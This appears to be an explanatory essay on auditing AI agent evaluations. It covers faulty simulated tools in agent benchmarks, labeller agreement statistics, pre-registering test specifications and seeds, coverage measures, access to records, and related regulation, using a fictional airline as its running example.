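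Builders of agent benchmarks usually write simple programs to stand in for real tools, and those programs can be wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang audited 34 tools meant to change data, drawn from four benchmarks. For each tool in three of the benchmarks, they wrote a contract, a YAML file that restates the tool's documentation as conditions a program can check. The program records the simulated data before and after calling the tool and compares the change with the contract. For the fourth benchmark, they read the code by hand.

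Seven tools were confirmed to be faulty. In τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the airline's cancellation tool doesn't make the cancelled seats available again. A programmer had left the note "Seats release not implemented!!!" in the code, where no agent would see it. The benchmark also includes a telephone company, whose documentation says that only an active line can receive more data. Someone had disabled the check that enforces this rule, so the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

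The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool replies that the request was "executed successfully" but changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader counts the success message as part of its evidence. The score therefore shows whether the agent sent a suitable request, but not whether it would notice that a record hadn't changed.

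These faults don't necessarily change published scores. None of τ²-bench's reference solutions triggers either of its faults. To test what happens when an agent does trigger one, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered 1,120 of the telephone tasks so that the agent suspends a line, adds data and reactivates the line. Every altered task received full marks. After they repaired the tool so that it no longer added data to a suspended line, every one failed. The experiment shows that a faulty tool can reverse a result, but not that this happens often.

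The checker missed most of the faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted, so the audit probably missed some faults too. In 29 of 33 misses, the contract covered the fault, but none of the test calls triggered it. More than half of the checks on τ²-bench (96 of 180) gave no verdict. The best estimate of how common such faults are comes from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, where the researchers examined all 25 tools that change data and found at least five that differ from their documentation.

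### What a specification could expose

A specification is most useful for finding missing conditions. Once the airline labels its real conversations with the specification's attributes, a program can list every pair that the tests lack. The same labels give each condition's share of real use, so the airline can also spot wrong proportions and reweight the results. Neither calculation would find the group bookings, because party size isn't an attribute. A random sample of real conversations would include them, but someone would still have to read them and notice what they had in common.

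Comparing formal descriptions mostly won't reveal unfaithful reproduction, because the real case and the simulated one can have the same description. For example, "payment service times out once" describes both a simulated service that loses the refund request and a real one that pays the refund but fails to confirm it. An agent that retries would pass the simulated test but refund the real customer twice. Checking the simulated service against a contract would reveal the problem only if the service violated its documentation, which may not cover this case.

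To find such differences, the airline would have to compare the same agent in the simulator and in real use, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. With the specification, it could make this comparison separately for each condition. If the agent fails on 41 per cent of simulated disruptions and 46 per cent of real ones, the airline would know to look at how the two kinds of disruption differ. The cause might be the payment service, the impatience of stranded passengers or an attribute missing from the specification.

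## Would formal specifications make agent evaluations auditable?

An evaluation is auditable if an outsider can recompute its figures from the specification and the records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions in which a system was measured are "part of the claim itself". On this view, "the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time" is incomplete until the airline states which requests, customers and faults the figure covers. A formal specification would state these conditions in a form that software can check.

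The case that this would make agent evaluations auditable needs five premises:

1. Developers can write down the conditions that matter.
2. People or programs can assign tests and real interactions to those conditions consistently.
3. Developers fix the list of conditions before testing and can't trim it afterwards.
4. Tests with higher coverage leave fewer failures undiscovered.
5. An auditor can see the records.

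The premise about undiscovered failures is the weakest, but an audit can do without most of it.

### Can developers write the conditions down?

People can ask an agent for anything they can type, so any list of uses may leave out a large part of real use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts that programmers had sent to coding agents and used a language model to sort them into seven purposes, such as debugging, plus "other". The model put 31.5 per cent under "other" and 18.2 per cent under the largest named purpose, understanding existing code. It saw each prompt without the rest of the conversation, so it could only label a reply such as "yes, the second one" as "other". This probably explains part of the 31.5 per cent, though it's hard to say how much.

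Many deployed agents do narrower work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) found that 16 of the 20 teams interviewed in 2025 used structured workflows. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical necessity and then identifies risks. A team could list the deployment conditions for such an agent much more easily than for a general coding assistant. Agents have taken on longer and more varied tasks since those interviews, so the proportion whose conditions are easy to list may have fallen.

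The list also doesn't have to be complete if the developer counts how often unlisted cases occur in real use. Like any untested cell, these cases can add at most their share of use to the overall failure rate. An airline could accept a share of 0.5 per cent, but a share of 31.5 per cent would leave the overall rate almost unknown.

However, this count misses some omissions. It includes undecided customers but not group bookings, which fit existing combinations because party size isn't an attribute. To find a missing attribute, somebody has to read real conversations and look for facts that changed the right answer but aren't in the specification. If 4 per cent of conversations concern groups, a random sample of 100 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one, but the sample would almost certainly miss a condition that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The premise is therefore reasonable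 for common conditions but doubtful for rare ones.

### Do labellers agree?

A specification is of little use to an auditor if two people would assign the same conversation to different cells. Researchers usually report the percentage of cases on which labellers agree, but this can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

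where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each labeller assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two studies with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students judged whether an agent had completed its task on a phone, and pairs of them agreed 88 per cent of the time. About half the runs were successful, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 50 per cent, and kappa would be about 0.77. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and two people marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in an agent's attempt at a problem. The model also agreed with the people 88 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.54, which implies chance agreement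 of about 74 per cent, presumably because most kinds of error are absent from most attempts.

Other studies have labelled attributes closer to those in the airline's specification. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined public conversations with a chatbot. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) labelled individual steps of agents' work, though its comparison with a human covers only 56 steps.

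| Study | Question | Labellers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Is the user objecting to the agent's work, and how? | Two people | 89% | 0.83 |
| Baumann and colleagues | What is the purpose of the prompt? | Two people | 76% | 0.71 |
| Stein | Does the tool read, analyse or change things? | People and a model | 81% | 0.7 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Is the user exacting, vague or changeable? | Two people | 79% | 0.66 |
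| Stein | Is the tool narrow or general? | People and a model | 72% | 0.3 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Did the chatbot complete the task? | Two people | 62% | 0.25 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Does this step contain planning? | A person and a model | Not given | 0.22 |

Agreement tends to be higher on what a user or tool visibly does than on matters of interpretation. *ATBench* (2026) found a similar difference in one set of 50 unsafe runs. Three annotators matched the final label for the resulting harm in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, but the label for how the agent had gone wrong in only 60 to 72 per cent.

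Some of the disagreement comes from bad categories. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two people mostly disagreed about conversations with no concrete task, such as when a user writes "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. A "no task" label would have settled many of these disagreements. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that agreement on types of failure began at a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. In the full labelling, a person and a language model reached 0.72 on one set of cases and 0.81 on another.

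Even an accurate labelling program can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a rare condition occurs. Suppose the airline has 10,000 real conversations, ten of them with children travelling alone, and its program wrongly marks 1 per cent of the adults as children. The program will count about 110 children, 11 times the true number, even though it labels about 99 per cent of the conversations correctly.

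The airline can correct for known error rates. If the program recognises a share a of the true cases and wrongly marks a share b of the others, then

true share = (reported share − b) / (a − b).

For example, if a program recognises 90 per cent of disrupted flights and wrongly marks 5 per cent of normal ones, it will report 13.5 per cent when the true share is 10 per cent. The formula recovers the true share, since (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. It doesn't show which conversations are mislabelled. It also works poorly for the children, because even a small error in estimating b, the rate at which normal cases are wrongly marked, would be larger than the share the airline wants to measure.

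A better answer to the whole objection is to use records instead of judgement wherever they exist. The airline's booking system already contains the fare, the traveller's age, the owner of the booking and any disruption to the flight. Only the request and the customer's manner require someone to interpret the conversation. Test cases generated from the specification come with labels, although somebody should check that the simulated customer followed the brief.

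An auditor should still look at how the developer measured agreement. Stein had people label tools without seeing the model's answer, whereas an earlier study asked people whether the model's answer was acceptable, a much easier standard to meet. Merging categories also raises agreement. Baumann and colleagues combined "library" and "developer tools" because their annotators often disagreed about which to choose. That was sensible, but merging cells can raise the coverage score too, so both figures may improve while the description becomes less informative.

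### Can developers fix the denominator in advance?

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that any coverage measure should have: adding tests must never lower it, the order of the tests must not affect it, and it must have a known maximum. The paper shows that a prominent measure for neural networks, based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary, has none of them. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score is 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does.

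A count of cells on a fixed list has all three properties. The guarantee no longer holds if developers can edit the list after seeing the results, for instance with an ignore clause.

But a rule against editing could penalise developers for adding something their specification left out. Suppose the airline has tested all 324 allowed combinations when it notices the group bookings. If it adds an attribute with two values, "one traveller" and "group", the list grows to 648 combinations and coverage drops from 100 to 50 per cent. If it adds the attribute but excludes groups, or does nothing, coverage stays at 100 per cent. The airline's score therefore falls only if it commits to testing groups.

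Version numbers solve most of this problem. The airline can publish its score on the original list and a second score on the revised list, with the reason for the change. To prove that the original list existed before the tests, it can publish the file's cryptographic hash beforehand, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character. It should also count the real conversations that its exclusions remove. If 4 per cent of customers turn out to be in groups, readers can see how much the 100 per cent figure leaves out.

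The sampling seed, the number that determines which random cases a program draws, needs similar protection. If an agent's true success rate is 95 per cent and each seed selects 1,000 cases, the results will vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A developer who tries 100 seeds and publishes the best result can expect to report about 96.7 per cent, and an auditor who reruns the program with that seed will get the same cases. The auditor should therefore choose the seed, or take it from a public lottery draw, after the developer has published the hash.

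### Does higher coverage mean fewer hidden failures?

The evidence is mixed, and some of the best-known results are discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, altering the images to activate more neurons. Of their 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. An airline that invents strange customers to fill its last empty cells might likewise end up with unrealistic tests. But neurons aren't deployment conditions, so the study is stronger evidence against neuron coverage than against coverage of a domain.

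For ordinary code, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that the coverage of tests written by language models correlated weakly to moderately with the number of real bugs they found, below 0.5 on every measure. The correlation was moderate to strong between averages for different models, so coverage may be more useful for comparing models than for comparing test suites from the same model.

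One reason for weak correlations is that a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites written by language models and selected for high coverage triggered between 25 and 78 per cent of the faults but detected at most 10 per cent. The other triggered faults went undetected because the tests had no suitable check on the result. Similarly, a conversation in which the payment service times out covers that condition even if the test only checks that the agent was polite.

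The choice of list also matters. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of a prompt, the text that describes what a program should do, the program's tests cover. Test suites with higher prompt coverage tended to detect more faults, even among suites of the same size. On two sets of programming problems, tests guided by prompt coverage found 31 and 28 faults that tests guided by code coverage missed, and missed only 4 and 5 that those tests found. This is encouraging for specifications, since a list of conditions resembles a description of the task more than lines of code. There is less evidence for agents. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, for instance, leaves to future work whether its structurally complete test suites would detect faults planted in a workflow.

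*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on missed combinations. Wan and Wang gave four models questions about images and disturbed both the image and the text. They used five kinds of image disturbance, including blur and noise, and five kinds of text disturbance, including typing errors and irregular spacing. Each kind had four strengths, so every question had 20 disturbed images, 20 disturbed texts and 400 combinations of the two. Because Wan and Wang ran all of them, they could work out exactly what a smaller test suite would have missed.

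In one case, the model Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "black", when the image was slightly blurred and when the question contained a few wrong characters. With both disturbances, it answered "brown". For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that passed all 40 single disturbances failed at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combinations failed.

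Wan and Wang then added 25 tests that combined every pair of disturbances at full strength. Of the questions that passed these too, 11 to 14 per cent still failed somewhere else among the 400. They also compared several ways to choose 25 combinations, which found the following shares of the vulnerable questions:

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
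| To cover every pair of values (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models had failed most often | 80% | 80% |

Covering every pair was clearly better than choosing at random, which agrees with the earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that this kind of coverage predicts how well test suites detect faults. But information about where failures occur helped more than coverage. The 64 designs all had 100 per cent pairwise coverage, yet they found anywhere from 41 to 61 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's vulnerable questions. These percentages won't carry over to agents, because the models tested are small and answer one question at a time. However, an agent with several tools and a long conversation has many more ways to combine conditions, so the problem is probably at least as serious there.

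The premise is therefore too strong. A high coverage score doesn't show that few failures remain. An auditor can rely on the weaker claim that tests provide no direct evidence about conditions they never included. This claim requires no correlation and is enough to check what an evaluation covered, which was the specification's purpose, but it is not enough to certify the agent as safe.

### Can an auditor see the records?

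Lin and colleagues note that the company operating a system usually has the best records of how often people used it, under what conditions, and how it failed, but also has the strongest interest in the evaluation's result. Excluding the company would often make a serious evaluation impossible, so they instead recommend openness about data and definitions, independent replication, and controlled access for outsiders.

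Privacy is an obstacle to auditing agent evaluations. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. A conversation about a missed flight can contain a passport number or a reason for travelling that the passenger wants kept private. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a competitor could learn a good deal from, for example, the share of conversations about refunds.

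Privacy is much less of a problem for the tests. Maria Keller is fictional, so the airline can publish every message she exchanged with the agent. Publishing the specification also reveals less than publishing a fixed set of questions, because developers who train an agent on the specification still don't know which cases the next seed will select.

The airline could publish only the number of real conversations in each cell. Outsiders could then recompute the coverage, the reweighted failure rate and the gap between tests and use, but they couldn't check whether the conversations belong in those cells. *How people use ChatGPT* makes this complaint about AI companies' usage reports. The companies sort conversations into categories chosen in advance and release summary statistics, so outside researchers can't try a different classification. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has a similar limit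 because its best forecasts depend on conversations that only OpenAI holds.

An auditor with confidential access could fill much of this gap without reading every conversation. If the auditor picks 299 conversations at random and agrees with every label, the airline's labelling error is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A public count of one child stranded in a particular week might identify a family, so the airline could merge cells with very small counts in the public version and show the auditor the full table. The public would then have to trust the auditor on these rare cases, which may matter most.

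Rerunning the tests is another partial check. The seed reproduces the selection of cases but not the conversations, because the same agent can act differently on the same case. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits. If a failed case passes when an auditor reruns it, the airline's record may still be correct. Comparing pass rates is more informative. If the airline reports a pass rate of 95 per cent, an auditor who reruns 200 randomly chosen cases should get a rate within about 3 points of that, and 85 per cent would call for an explanation.

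### What a specification would cost

Few teams evaluate their agents in a way that fits easily into a table of cells. According to Pan and colleagues, 74 per cent of deployed agents rely on people to check their work, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks. Those teams relied on users' feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. These methods cover conditions as often as they arise in real use, without anyone having to list them, but an outsider can't tell from the results which conditions occurred.

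The five teams that built test sets found the work expensive or hard to reuse elsewhere. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data took months. One company that makes voice agents gives each client its own tools and local dialogue, which made a standard test set impractical.

Writing a specification like the airline's might take a few days, since it has little more than a dozen lines. Measuring frequencies and keeping them up to date would take most of the time. If two people each label the same 1,000 real conversations, at three minutes per conversation, the labelling takes 100 hours, not including time to discuss disagreements. New tools and policies would require further work. A supplier with many clients could avoid some of this work by using one taxonomy for all of them and changing only the tools, exclusions and frequencies for each client.

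Lin and colleagues advise planning the evaluation before deployment, because information that nobody recorded at the time may be impossible to recover. The flight's status, for example, is easy to store with each conversation but could be difficult to reconstruct a year later. A full specification would probably not be worth the money for an agent that drafts internal emails for a person to read before sending. It is much easier to justify for an agent that pays refunds or handles insurance claims without a person approving each decision.

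### What the law requires

Vehicle regulations already require evidence from real roads, but they do not always require a record of the conditions in which it was collected. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports lack a measure of exposure, so a company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes. For years, California collected both mileage and "disengagements", in which a test vehicle stops driving itself. The state describes these reports as records of each company's own activity, not as comparisons between companies, because the companies chose different routes and conditions.

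The United Nations' drafts of a regulation on automated driving systems instead require a manufacturer to describe the operational design domain and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Authorities then audit the manufacturer's processes and run tests. The drafts do not prescribe a machine-readable language for the domain or a minimum coverage figure.

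The EU's AI Act applies to software agents too. Its nearest equivalent to a domain is the "intended purpose", the use that the provider intends for a system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must write technical documentation that states this purpose and includes the test procedures, metrics, and dated and signed test reports. They must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing and use test data that are sufficiently representative for the purpose.

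These duties overlap with several of the premises, since the provider has to state conditions, fix some criteria in advance and show the documentation to the authorities on request. But the provider can state the purpose in ordinary prose, and the Act doesn't require a coverage figure. Two providers could describe the same purpose at very different levels of detail and both comply. An airline's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

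The duties are also not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, and for most agents afterwards, a machine-readable specification will be voluntary unless customers or insurers ask for one.

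### The least an auditable report would contain

A report would need at least six items for an outsider to recompute its coverage and compare the tests with real use.

| Item | For the airline | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned taxonomy | The attributes and their values, version 1 | See which distinctions the airline made |
| Specification | The domain, frequencies and exclusions, with a hash published before testing | Count the allowed combinations and check for later changes |
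| Sampling seed | A number from a public draw, with the program that uses it | Reproduce the selection of test cases |
| Assignment rule | Booking records for fare and flight; a labelling guide for request and manner, with agreement figures | Assign a sample of cases again |
| Counts per cell | Tests, failures and real conversations for each combination | Recompute coverage, failure rates and weights |
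| Real cases that fit no cell | Conversations that the specification excludes, and those it can't describe | Limit how much the missing conditions could matter |

Lin and colleagues would add a statement of which claim the figures are meant to support and who controlled the data. The report must also identify the version of the agent, including its tools and any rules active during the tests.

Reporting the counts per cell keeps a single coverage score from misleading readers. If the airline drew 1,000 cases at random from its specification, the sample would cover only about 60 of the 324 combinations, or 19 per cent. Yet the missing combinations would make up only about 2 per cent of conversations, if the stated frequencies are right. Those tests might satisfy a reader who cares about the average customer but not one who cares about children travelling alone, because the sample would probably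 include at most one such child.
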